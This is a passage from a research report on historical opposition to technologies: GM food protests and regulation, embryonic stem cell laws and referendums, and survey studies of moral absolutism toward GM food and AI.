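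After ballot measures to require labels on GM food failed, Vermont's legislature passed a labeling law that took effect in July 2016. Several large manufacturers began labeling products nationwide because separate packaging for one small state was impractical. Congress overrode the state laws the same month. The federal law, in force for all covered foods since 2022, requires companies to disclose "bioengineered" ingredients but lets them use a code that shoppers have to scan. By then GM varieties made up over 90 percent of American maize and soybeans, according to Pechlaner's *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* (2023).

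### What the comparison can establish

Europe and the United States are easier to compare than most cases because the same genetically modified soybean was introduced in both. But they also differed in their experience of BSE, trust in regulators, the structure of the grocery trade, the number of small farms and the strength of Green parties, among other things. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered, or whether British supermarkets would have given way in 1999 without BSE.

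Case histories are more useful for establishing the order of events. European approvals had stalled by 1998, before most British chains acted, so the supermarkets' announcements of February 1999 cannot have started the moratorium. National politics better explains the moratorium. Austria's government, for example, was already promoting organic farming, and Italy's parliament was subsidizing local specialties. The retailers' fear explains why GM food disappeared from shops and stayed away after the moratorium ended.

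Countries within Europe are not independent tests either. Levidow found that companies facing angry customers in some countries changed their ingredients across the continent, so a country with hardly any protest could still end up with GM-free shelves. A country-by-country comparison of protest and results would therefore underestimate what protest achieved.

Interviews and company records can show what managers said they feared, which is stronger evidence that protest led to withdrawal than the fact that the two coincided. The findings still depend on what researchers choose to look for. Messer praised Schurman and Munro's detailed accounts but objected that their categories left out evidence that did not fit, such as many industry scientists' sincere belief that they were working to end hunger.

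### Who joined, and over what

Small farmers saw GM crops as a threat to their livelihoods. In France, the Confédération Paysanne said that GM seed would make its members dependent on multinational companies and threaten their skills and the reputation of French produce. In Italy, the main farmers' association, with about a million members, joined environmental groups and retailers in opposing GM crops. Larger commercial farmers in France wanted the new crops, so the dispute was partly between kinds of farming.

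Environmental groups objected to risks that would be hard to reverse, such as genes spreading to wild plants. They also supplied staff, money and experience from earlier campaigns, including those against nuclear power. Consumer organizations often did not object to the technology itself but asked for labels and stricter testing. The whole coalition could agree on labels, since people could want them out of fear for their health or dislike of Monsanto.

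Critics of corporate power made corporations the campaign's main target. When José Bové of the Confédération Paysanne went on trial in 2000 for helping to dismantle a McDonald's restaurant, tens of thousands of people gathered in Millau. This was probably the largest crowd associated with the French campaign, but many were there to protest against global trade in general.

Religious objections received attention but mobilized few people. In 1998 the Prince of Wales wrote that genetic modification took humans into realms that belong to God. The same year a group that included rabbis and Christian clergy sued the American government, partly because unlabeled modified food could prevent believers from following their religious dietary rules. They lost in 2000. Many people tell pollsters that modified food is wrong whatever its benefits, but churches never organized against it as they did against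 embryo research.

Europeans also distinguished between uses of genetic engineering. Seifert found that the media and the public regarded medical biotechnology as valuable and agricultural biotechnology as a threat that benefited companies. In 1998, two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected broad restrictions on genetic engineering after researchers and drug companies campaigned against the restrictions. In 2005, 56 percent approved a five-year moratorium that covered only farming. If most opponents had thought altering genes was wrong in itself, they would probably have objected to both uses.

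The grievance over imposed risk, including the lack of consent, seems to have drawn the most people. Protest spread when unlabeled food arrived, and the demand for labels attracted groups that would not have supported a ban. *Go Mobilize*, an essay on lessons from these protests for campaigns to pause AI, concludes that injustice mobilizes the public while reasoned arguments about risk do not. But the biggest surge of British coverage followed Pusztai's claim that GM potatoes had harmed rats, so fear for health must have mattered too. His removal made the story about both danger and injustice, and nobody can tell from the history which mattered more.

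### Seeds and prices in India

In India, the conflict began with farmers. In November 1998, members of a farmers' movement in the state of Karnataka burned trial plots of Monsanto's cotton in a campaign called "Cremate Monsanto." Many farmers save seed from one harvest to plant the next, and they had heard that the company was bringing in "terminator" plants with sterile seeds. The technology had been patented, but the cotton in the trials did not contain it.

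Farmers elsewhere in India soon wanted Bt cotton, which makes a protein that kills some insect pests. In 2001 officials discovered that farmers in Gujarat were growing thousands of hectares of it from unapproved seed, and the farmers resisted orders to destroy the plants. The national government approved Bt cotton in 2002, and within about a decade it covered more than 90 percent of India's cotton land. The dispute then moved to the price of seed. In 2006 the state of Andhra Pradesh challenged Monsanto's fees before the competition authorities and cut the price of a packet by more than half, to 750 rupees.

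Indian regulators cleared a genetically modified eggplant in 2009. The environment minister then held seven public meetings, which about 8,000 people attended, and several state governments objected to the crop. In February 2010 he suspended the approval indefinitely. Many of the objections were about safety, because people eat eggplant almost every day, but farmers also raised concerns about seed ownership.

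Like the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire, Indian cotton growers objected mainly to the terms on which they got the technology. Those who expected to profit from it became its defenders. In 2019, about a thousand farmers gathered in Maharashtra to plant unapproved GM cotton in public. Opposition over livelihoods can therefore turn into organized support for the technology within a few years.

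### Misinformation, trust and control

*Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* attributes most of the opposition to GM food to misinformation about risks to health and the environment. Campaigners did spread false or exaggerated claims. Reviewers for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged Pusztai's experiments too flawed to support his conclusions, and large scientific reviews have found approved GM foods no riskier than comparable conventional foods.

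But misinformation does not explain why the results differed. The same essay reports that 39 percent of American adults thought GM foods were generally worse for health, while 88 percent of the members of a large American scientific society thought they were safe to eat. Many Americans were therefore also misinformed, yet their supermarkets kept selling GM foods. Europeans' distrust of food regulators also had a factual basis, since officials had given them false assurances about beef.

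Researchers led by Claire Marris held 55 discussion groups about genetically modified crops with members of the public in five European countries around 2000. Participants seldom based their objections on mistaken beliefs about genetics. They asked who needed the crops, who had decided to introduce them and who would be responsible if something went wrong, and they cited how institutions had behaved in the past. In a British public debate in 2003, people new to the subject became more hostile to the crops as they learned about them, though some of what they learned came from campaigners.

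Small groups cannot show what most Europeans believed, and people may offer sensible reasons for a view that began with a frightening headline. Distrust also makes false claims easier to believe. Even so, the success of the labeled tomato purée suggests that many people would accept GM food if they could choose it, and that better information would not have been enough while regulators refused to label other GM foods.

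### Gene editing and the rules of 2026

Newer methods let breeders change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU's GM laws covered plants made this way. Bosse (2026), in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation*, dates the effort to change those laws from that decision. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved new rules by 431 votes to 201, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update* (2026).

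The rules divide the plants into two categories. The EU will treat a plant like any other crop if breeders have made only a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could also have produced. Its seed must carry a label, but food made from it need not. More heavily altered plants stay under the GM rules, as do all plants that resist weedkillers or make insecticides, including the types of soybean and maize that caused the disputes of the 1990s. The rules begin to apply on 17 July 2028, according to *Review 606* from GMWatch, a group that opposes GM crops.

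Opponents now talk more about ownership than about health risks. European Coordination Via Campesina, which represents small farmers, calls patents the main concern of farmers and small seed breeders in *European Parliament approves the deregulation of GMO-NGT plants* (2026). It fears that companies could sue growers whose ordinary plants happen to have a patented trait. The Parliament asked for labels and a ban on such patents in 2024 but later dropped both demands. Copa-Cogeca, which represents mainstream farm organizations and cooperatives, welcomed the new rules.

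The opposition has turned to the courts. In September a group of farm businesses and associations asked an EU court to annul the regulation, as the German newspaper taz reported in *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* (2026). In England, where gene-edited food has had its own rules since late 2025, campaigners won a High Court ruling in June 2026 that the government had unlawfully removed mandatory labels. A lawsuit needs a few determined claimants and some money, so these cases are weak evidence of how many people would join a boycott.

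If shoppers cannot identify gene-edited food, they will find it harder to put pressure on supermarkets. A supermarket that wanted to promise food without gene-edited ingredients would have to follow the seed labels through its whole supply chain. But unlabeled food helped start the protests of 1996. In *New GMOs* (2026), a statement published by EUbusiness, Friends of the Earth Europe expects no gene-edited plants to be ready for sale in the next few years, so European shoppers have nothing to boycott yet.

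## Laws and referendums on embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can develop into every type of cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to replace tissue destroyed by disease or injury. They usually take the cells from five-day-old embryos left over from in vitro fertilization (IVF), a fertility treatment. The cells can keep dividing for months or years, and scientists call each such population a line. Removing the cells destroys the embryo. People who believe an embryo is a person see this as killing one human being to help others, which they consider wrong however many patients it might cure.

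The dispute over embryonic stem cells is a good test of whether moral conviction can produce mass opposition without other grievances, because few disputes over technology isolate a moral objection so well. Embryo research put almost nobody out of work and exposed no neighbors to danger, and most of its opponents had nothing to gain by stopping it.

### Funding bans and vetoes in the United States

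The American restrictions are older than the technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* traces them to the 1970s, when federal rules required an ethics board to review any IVF study seeking federal money. The government dissolved the board in 1980 and never appointed another, so it funded no such studies. Congress dropped the rule in 1993, and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, prepared to fund research on embryos left over from IVF. In January 1996, Congress blocked that funding with the Dickey Amendment, a clause in a spending law that bars federal health money from research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. Congress has renewed it every year since.

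Scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in November 1998, using private money. Lawyers for the Clinton administration decided that the cells were not embryos, so NIH could fund work on them if someone else had paid to destroy the embryo. NIH had not yet awarded any grants when George W. Bush became president. On 9 August 2001 he announced that the government would fund research only on cell lines that already existed. NIH first listed 78 lines, of which only 21 proved usable. Researchers with private or state money could still legally destroy embryos in most states.

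Congress voted twice to fund work on newer lines. The House passed the first bill by 238 to 194 in 2005, and the Senate passed it by 63 to 37 in July 2006. Bush used the first veto of his presidency on it, and the House vote to override, 235 to 193, fell short of two-thirds. He vetoed a similar bill in June 2007. Opponents of the research were by then a minority in both chambers, and CBS News reported in *Bush Vetoes Stem Cell Bill* that most of the public also disagreed with him. But a veto stands if about a third of one chamber supports it, so the opponents could keep the policy without persuading most people.

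Barack Obama lifted Bush's limit in March 2009, and by January 2013 NIH had approved 200 lines. Opponents sued, arguing that the Dickey Amendment also ruled out research on cells from destroyed embryos. A judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that the policy harmed them. An appeals court revived it because two plaintiffs, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, worked with adult stem cells and would face more competition for NIH grants. The opponents' moral objection got a hearing only because these two could claim harm to their livelihoods.

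In August 2010 the judge halted federal funding for the research. The halt lasted 17 days, according to Scientific American. The appeals court found in *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2012) that NIH had interpreted the amendment reasonably, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in January 2013.

### What voters decided

Voters in several places also had a say:

| Vote | What a yes vote supported | Yes vote |
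|---|---|---|
| California 2004 | $3 billion for stem cell research | 59% |
| Switzerland 2004 | Letting scientists take stem cells from leftover embryos | 66% |
| Italy 2005 | Ending a ban on embryo research | 88%, but turnout was too low to count |
| Missouri 2006 | Protecting any stem cell research that federal law allows | 51% |
| New Jersey 2007 | $450 million for stem cell research | 47% |
| Michigan 2008 | Ending most state limits on embryo research | 53% |
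| California 2020 | Another $5.5 billion for research | 51% |

California's Proposition 71 of 2004 was a response to Bush's policy. Oransky's *California OKs stem cell measure* reports little organized opposition. Opponents included the Catholic bishops, the California Pro-life Council and the evangelical organization Focus on the Family, but their campaign was called Doctors, Patients and Taxpayers for Fiscal Responsibility, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)*. They evidently expected to win more votes by arguing about public debt than about embryos. The 41 percent who voted no therefore included people with no moral objection, and the same is probably true of the majority who voted no in New Jersey.

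Missouri's Amendment 2 is a better test because it didn't commit state money. It passed with 51.1 percent in the preliminary count, a margin of about 47,000 votes (Elliott, *Missouri voters protect stem-cell research*, 2006). Supporters raised $28.7 million, of which $27 million came from Jim and Virginia Stowers, who founded a medical research institute (Baptist News Global). Opponents had nearly $27 million less to spend (Associated Press, *Stem cell opponents to continue seeking restrictions in Missouri*, 2006). Supporters thus spent about $27 per vote won, and opponents spent less than $2.

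Churches probably made up for much of this difference. Missouri Baptists gave only $100,000, but they and other evangelicals campaigned alongside Catholics, according to The Baptist Courier's *Ballot issues in other states*. Congregations already meet every week, so churches can reach them without television advertising. The close result doesn't prove that the campaign changed many minds, since many churchgoers might have voted no without it.

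### Germany and Italy

German law has been stricter than American law. The Embryo Protection Act of 1990 made it a crime to use a human embryo for research, regardless of who funded it. When German scientists wanted to import stem cells, members of parliament debated the question without party discipline. In 2002 they voted 360 to 190 for a Stem Cell Act that generally bans imports but allows approved projects to use lines created before 1 January 2002. In 2008 parliament moved the date to 1 May 2007. Like Bush, it accepted the use of cells from embryos already destroyed but did not want to encourage more destruction.

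Opponents of embryonic stem cell research were a broader group in Germany than in America. The Catholic Church and many Protestants objected, as did many Greens and disability groups, and politicians of several parties recalled the medical crimes of the Nazis. Germans go to church much less than Americans do. Moral objections can therefore produce strict laws without a large religious public, at least where secular politicians share them. The German debate took place mainly in parliament, expert commissions and newspapers rather than in the streets.

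Italy's parliament banned embryo research and restricted IVF in 2004. The Radicals, a small secular party, worked with allies to collect enough signatures to force a referendum in June 2005 on repealing parts of the law. Such a referendum is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the head of the Italian bishops' conference, urged people to stay at home, and only about 26 percent voted.

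The abstention tactic turned the free-rider problem to the Church's advantage. Catholics who stayed away out of conviction and people who simply didn't bother to vote had the same effect on the result, so the Church didn't have to mobilize anyone. Of those who voted, 88 percent chose to end the research ban, but they made up only about 23 percent of the electorate.

The bishops' campaign may not have made much difference. Turnout was also about 26 percent in a 2003 referendum on protection from dismissal, on which the Church ran no such campaign, and no Italian referendum since 1995 had reached the required turnout. Embryo research evidently mattered too little to most Italians to get them to vote, but turnout doesn't measure how many agreed with the Church. Italy's Constitutional Court later struck down several of the limits on IVF after couples sued, but it left the research ban in place.

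### Organizations instead of crowds

The objection to embryo research spread through churches and a decades-old anti-abortion movement, which already had members, lawyers, money and allies in Congress. For eight years, opponents also had a president who agreed with them. The Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal organization founded in the 1990s, helped represent Sherley and Deisher, according to The Washington Times (2013). The anti-abortion movement still relies on its established groups and political ties. After Democrats won control of Congress in 2026, dozens of these groups sent President Trump a joint letter asking him to veto abortion-rights bills, as Ertelt (2026) reported in *Dozens of Pro-Life Groups Urge Trump to Veto Any Democrat Pro-Abortion Bills*.

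There is little sign of street protest against stem cell research. Baptist News Global reported that around the time of the 2006 veto, families whose children had begun life as donated frozen embryos appeared around Washington with the bill's opponents. Bush announced the veto with 18 of these families around him. The children helped the public associate a cluster of cells too small to see clearly with a human face, a tactic consistent with Jasper's theory of moral shocks. But the bill's supporters pointed out that only about 100 such children had been born, while clinics stored some 400,000 frozen embryos.

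No researcher seems to have counted stem cell protests as Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear ones, so small vigils and pickets may have gone unrecorded, but a march of tens of thousands would have been national news. Written comments are another rough measure. Counting both supporters and opponents, NIH received about 50,000 comments on its draft rules in 2000 and about 49,000 in 2009. The 1997 proposal on GM ingredients in organic food drew more than 275,000.

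Religious people were also divided. The Presbyterian Church (USA) and the main organization of Orthodox Jewish congregations supported research on leftover embryos. Some opponents of abortion did too, including Bill Frist, the Senate Republican leader, who criticized Bush's first veto. An objection that depends on one view of when a person's life begins will not unite all religious people, or even all opponents of abortion.

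### Patients, celebrities and scientists

People who hoped for cures organized in support of the research and eventually won more than its opponents did. The actor Christopher Reeve, paralyzed in a riding accident, lobbied for the research until his death in 2004. Nancy Reagan supported it after her husband, the former president, developed Alzheimer's disease. In 2006 the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, appeared in a television advertisement for a Missouri Senate candidate who supported Amendment 2. Patient groups and universities lobbied together, and in 2004 more than 200 House members and 58 senators wrote to Bush asking him to change his policy.

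These campaigners had their own moral argument, that clinics would discard many of the embryos anyway and that it was wrong to let patients suffer for the sake of embryos nobody would use. They also had a personal stake that most opponents lacked. Robert Klein, a real-estate developer who led the campaign for Proposition 71 and gave it about $3 million of his own money, had a son with diabetes and a mother with Alzheimer's. In Olson's terms, Klein and the Stowers cared enough and were rich enough to pay for a campaign whether or not anyone else contributed. The countermobilization therefore wasn't a mass street movement either.

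California's Proposition 71 provided $3 billion over about ten years, although not all of it was for embryonic cells. That was about $300 million a year, more than three times the $88 million NIH spent on human embryonic stem cell research in 2008, the last full year under Bush's policy. Opponents had provoked the state into promising this money by restricting federal funding. The restrictions still made research slower and more expensive, because scientists who used newer cell lines had to set up separate laboratories to keep federal money out of the work.

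### Cells without embryos

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and colleagues at Kyoto University added four genes to mouse skin cells and made them behave like embryonic stem cells. The next year, his group and one in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. The resulting cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, can be made without destroying embryos, so people on both sides of the debate could support the same research. The columnist Charles Krauthammer, who had opposed creating embryos for research, wrote in November 2007 that the debate was over.

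Compensation doesn't answer a moral objection, but a substitute for embryonic stem cells can if people object to how scientists get the cells and not to what they do with them. A substitute for the machines would not have helped the croppers of Yorkshire, because they objected to losing their work, whatever replaced it.

It is hard to say how much the reprogrammed cells calmed the dispute. Obama changed the funding policy only 16 months after the human cells appeared, which gave supporters most of what they wanted and left opponents to challenge the policy in court. Hopes of quick cures had faded too. The company Geron began treating patients with spinal injuries but stopped in 2011 for financial reasons, after four patients had shown no sign of recovery. Many scientists also said they still needed embryonic cells, partly to check whether the reprogrammed ones were equivalent.

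Opponents have since gained a new argument, that reprogrammed cells make embryonic ones unnecessary. In January 2026, NIH stopped approving new embryonic lines while it considers whether other cells could replace them (NIH, 2026). The immediate effect is small, because scientists may still use federal money to study the 503 approved lines and NIH had not added one since December 2023. NIH gave scientific reasons, including that its funding for embryonic cells had leveled off since 2019 while funding for reprogrammed cells kept rising. That month it also ended support for research on tissue from aborted fetuses, and its director, Jay Bhattacharya, spoke more directly about morality. Ertelt (2026), in *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research*, quotes him as calling the use of such tissue "morally abhorrent."

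The groups that responded to the pause resembled those of twenty years earlier. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic organizations sent a joint comment, as did an anti-abortion research institute. On the other side, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR, 2026) called embryonic cells irreplaceable and asked NIH to lift the pause. Companies are running late-stage trials of embryonic-cell treatments for type 1 diabetes and Parkinson's disease. If one of these treatments succeeds, patients will again have something specific to lose.

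### Abortion as a mass movement

Opposition to embryonic stem cell research may need to be studied together with opposition to abortion. The March for Life has brought large crowds to Washington nearly every January since 1974. The anti-abortion movement survived almost fifty years of defeat on its main demand, and its members kept marching after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion in 2022. Most of them gain nothing for themselves. If opposition to embryo research is a branch of this movement, the case shows how long a moral objection can keep people active.

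But the anti-abortion movement contributed lawyers and lobbyists to the stem cell issue more than it contributed protesters. One possible explanation is that opponents didn't need to march while President Bush was protecting their position. However, after they lost the White House in 2009, they went to court instead of marching. This isn't a clean test of the explanation, because reprogrammed cells were by then available as an alternative to embryonic ones. Location may also have mattered, since protesters can gather at an abortion clinic and address the people there, but a rule about federal grants has no comparable site.

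Fertility clinics also discard embryos, and they have addresses where opponents could protest. A survey published in 2003 found that patients had set aside only about 11,000 of nearly 400,000 frozen embryos for research. Yet opponents campaigned much harder against research than against IVF, which has helped millions of families have children. When Alabama's supreme court ruled in February 2024 that frozen embryos counted as children under a wrongful death law, clinics suspended treatment and patients rallied at the statehouse. The state's Republican legislature gave the clinics legal protection within three weeks. So the belief that embryos are people does not by itself predict what people will campaign against. Opponents seem to hold back when many voters, including some of their own members, want the technology.

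The sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed anti-abortion activists in four American cities for *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008). Many had been undecided about abortion, or had supported the right to it, when they first took part. A friend or someone at church had usually invited them, and their convictions became firm later. The size of the anti-abortion movement therefore depends partly on those invitations, not only on how many people already felt strongly.

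## Surveys of moral objection to modified food and AI

Churches and anti-abortion groups had already organized many of the people who opposed embryonic stem cell research. People who think a technology is wrong but belong to no such group seldom appear in membership lists or counts of protests, so researchers need surveys to find them. Psychologists have used one question to identify people who would ban GM food whatever its risks and benefits, and some now ask similar questions about AI. They have found far more moral objection than the history of protest would suggest, but they disagree about whether respondents mean their answers literally.

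### The "no matter what" question

In an ordinary poll, someone who fears that GM food causes cancer gives the same answer as someone who thinks scientists should never alter genes. Only the first person has a reason to reconsider if the food proves safe. To tell such people apart, *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) uses questions from research on protected values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. For example, many people think selling human organs is wrong even if a market in them would make people better off on average.

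Scott and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with four statements about genetically engineering plants and animals. They classified those who disagreed with "I do not oppose this" as opponents, and opponents who also agreed that the practice "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" as absolutists. The other two statements were that allowing a little is as wrong as allowing twice as much, and that the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it. About 80 percent of participants answered both of these the same way they answered the statement about a ban.

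In the summer of 2013, Scott and colleagues surveyed 1,022 Americans who matched the population in age, gender and income. They excluded people who failed attention checks or contradicted themselves, which left 803 respondents. Of these, 515 (64 percent) opposed genetic modification, and 366 of the opponents (71 percent) would ban it regardless of its risks and benefits. These absolutists made up a little over 45 percent of the 803 respondents.

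Some participants may not have had a firm view before the survey, which only let them agree or disagree. In another American survey that year, 54 percent of people said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. The statement "I do not oppose this" is also easy to misread. Scott and colleagues excluded 56 people who agreed with it and then said they wanted a ban.

The "no matter what" question is still stricter than some alternatives, because respondents are at least told to set consequences aside. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of attitudes to military AI, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons by whether people agreed, for example, that using them is morally unacceptable. Someone who objects only because the weapons might kill civilians by mistake could also agree.

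### The United States, Germany and France

Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 1,599 people in three countries. The same team's 2019 presentation, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, reported results as shares of the whole population, apparently from the same surveys. If so, the data are several years older than the article.

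| Country | Do not oppose it | Oppose it, but not regardless | Would ban it regardless | Absolutists as a share of opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% | 81.3% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% | 87.4% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% | 93.1% |

In all three countries, only a small group of people opposed GM food but would accept it for a large enough benefit. Absolutists, who opposed it whatever the benefit, cared more about the issue than other opponents did, were less willing to eat the food and supported restrictions more strongly. They also said they were more willing to take part in activism.

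Arguments about benefits seem to have little effect on absolutists. In a pilot study by Scott and colleagues, online participants rated ten arguments for genetic modification, including one that it could prevent blindness in poor people who lack vitamin A. Of those who read the arguments before answering the "no matter what" question, 29 percent were absolutists, compared with 35 percent of those who answered it first. Chance could easily explain the difference, but with only 337 usable answers, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

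Moral arguments may work better. Inbar and colleagues reported in the 2019 presentation that 31 percent of absolutists, who wanted a ban "no matter what," changed their minds after reading a single message that answered moral objections. Three other messages changed the minds of 9 to 18 percent. The presentation gave few details of the messages, so this evidence is preliminary. If the result holds up, it supports the idea that the objection is moral and shows that some absolutists would reconsider.

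### Disgust or worry

Scott and colleagues thought disgust helps explain absolute opposition. Participants in their 2013 survey imagined someone eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk and rated their own disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. Other psychologists disputed the disgust explanation for several years, and the dispute affects how to classify the grievance. If opponents mainly worry about harm, many have an imposed-risk grievance, which labels or evidence of safety might settle, but if the food revolts them, evidence of safety will not reduce their opposition much.

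Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the 2013 data and calculated that perceived risk explained over 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' support for restrictions as disgust did. This ratio is too high because their method attributes almost all the variation that the two predictors jointly explain to the stronger one. But risk was also a much stronger predictor than disgust in the original analysis by Scott and colleagues, with standardized coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12.

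Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath*, suspected that people call many things disgusting that merely bother them. They asked 130 students to rate how disgusting they found seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or shaking a sweaty hand. Three weeks earlier or later, the students rated how strongly each event provoked specific reactions, such as nausea or feeling "creeped out." In a later survey, they rated how strongly they agreed with banning GM food whatever its benefits. Support for a ban had a correlation of 0.25 with "disgusting" ratings and 0.25 with feeling creeped out, but only 0.03 with nausea, gagging and loss of appetite. Royzman and colleagues interpret feeling creeped out as unease about an uncertain threat.

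Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that disgust is broader than nausea, since people also recoil from things they would never eat, such as sores and insects. In a survey they reported, 1,559 American, German and French people chose the facial expression that best matched their reaction to someone eating GM food. When the food was an apple, 23 percent chose a disgusted face and 19 percent a fearful one, compared with 31 and 20 percent for salmon. The rest chose an angry or neutral face. Disgust was therefore more common than fear, but only a minority chose it.

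The answer options seem to have strongly affected these results. *Measurement is the core disgust problem* (Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that varied how 922 online participants could describe their feelings about genetic engineering for food. When the only options were "angry" and "disgusted," 62 percent chose "disgusted." When there were twelve options, 3 percent chose "grossed out." Among absolutists given the twelve options, 27 percent felt suspicious, 22 percent worried and 7 percent grossed out. When people wrote freely, fewer than 2 percent used a word for disgust, and only about 14 percent mentioned any emotion at all.

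Some of the drop may be because "grossed out" is slangier than "disgusted," but the free answers support the same conclusion. Worry and suspicion seem to be more common than disgust, even among people who say the risks make no difference to their view.

### Do absolutists mean it?

Gray and Schein called this attitude "empty absolutism." They argued that people are bad at predicting how they would react in a world very different from their own, and that opponents of GM food cannot really imagine it being safe and useful. They compared the question to asking whether governments should ban child prostitution no matter how great the benefits. Almost everyone would say yes, but their reason would be that it harms children.

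People who want to ban child prostitution because of the harm it does would still refuse to allow it in exchange for economic gains. In the research on protected values, an absolute value is one that people won't bargain over, and they may well have adopted it because they see a terrible harm. The "no matter what" question can therefore identify people who refuse to bargain, but it doesn't show whether they think the practice is wrong in itself.

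Other evidence suggests that survey measures of moral absolutism often pick up fear of harm. Cusimano and colleagues found that 60 percent of absolutists mentioned only harm and risk in their open-ended answers. Royzman and colleagues found that students who wanted to ban GM food whatever its benefits tended to feel the same way about nuclear power and embryonic stem cells. Few people have the same moral reason to object to all three, so some of the answers probably reflect a general wariness of new technology. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* likewise argues that people oppose GM food because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value.

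Many American absolutists must have eaten GM ingredients regularly, but this doesn't show that they were insincere. Labels weren't compulsory at the time of the survey, so they could have eaten these ingredients unknowingly.

A better test is to offer people specific benefits and find out how large a benefit they need before they drop their objection. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered such an experiment with about 1,500 American adults. In scenarios that include autonomous weapons and AI judges, participants state the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost that would make them accept a decision by AI. Anyone who names an improvement is not an absolutist. A donation task with incentives is included to check what participants say against what they do.

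### Moral objections to AI

Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues applied the same approach to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They first measured how far American news headlines presented AI as a matter of right and wrong, covering 69,890 headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to a summary reproduced on Marginal Revolution, AI scored slightly above GM organisms and vaccines. Its score rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

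Journalists and editors choose headlines, so headlines are only indirect evidence of what the public thinks. The comparison with GM organisms also begins about twenty years after the main disputes over them, so AI in its most controversial years may have scored about as high as GM food did in fairly quiet ones.

The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about four uses of AI: art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Most participants did not oppose using AI. Most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that this was true of opponents of AI art, legal tools and companions, but not of opponents of chatbots. Michael Inzlicht, whose laboratory did the research, stresses in an introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *Some Things Are Not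 Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026) that people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud.

People who objected morally to one use tended to object to the others. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues take this as a sign of one general moral sentiment about AI rather than a separate judgment about each use. But people also distinguish between uses. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 applications. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91 percent of the variation in how acceptable the applications were. These findings are compatible, because one person may be more hostile to AI in general than another while both find a romantic chatbot worse than a spelling checker.

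Finally, some of the same participants did a grading task in which they could benefit from using AI. Those whose moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42 percent less. Some participants had reported their views up to 573 days before the task, so those views can't have been excuses they made up afterward for not using AI.

This is better evidence than a stated intention, because people passed up something they could have gained. But it doesn't prove that moral views caused the difference, since people who moralize AI may also have less practice with it or think it makes more mistakes. Declining to use AI is also what Hirschman called exit, which a person can do without joining a campaign to stop others from using it.

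### Which jobs people would give to machines

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School got results that seem much more favorable to AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes their survey of 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Participants rated whether AI should do each job, first with its current abilities and then assuming it could do the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30 percent (about 280) to 58 percent (about 545).

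Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, meaning the feeling that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. They put 12 percent of occupations, or about 113, in a group that people wanted to keep off-limits however good AI became. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the study, lists some of the scores on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Job | Repugnance (rounded) |
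|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.9 |
| Childcare workers | 5.9 |
| Couples and family therapists | 5.6 |
| Judges and hearing officers in government agencies | 5.6 |
| Athletes | 5.5 |
| Switchboard operators | 2.5 |
| Transportation planners | 2.4 |
| File clerks | 2.2 |

Most of the jobs at the top involve caring for people, judging them or leading them in worship. Athletes presumably rank high because a race between machines would defeat the purpose of racing. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation, so the exact order is uncertain. But the gap between clergy and file clerks is too large to be due to chance in who answered.

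The occupations where people resisted AI tended to pay more than the others. People were willing to let machines replace cashiers to a greater extent than current technology allows, so cashiers who fear for their jobs can't count on the public to find their replacement immoral.

The increase from 30 to 58 percent may overstate how readily people would accept better AI. Participants gave both ratings in the same survey, so some may have assumed that better technology ought to change their answer. Gray and Schein doubt that people answering hypothetical questions can reliably predict that they would always object, and the same doubt applies to predictions that they would stop objecting.

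### How both results can hold

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that most opponents of AI would not change their minds, while Friis and Riley found that better performance would win support for AI in hundreds more occupations. The two findings have different denominators: opponents in the first study and occupations in the second.

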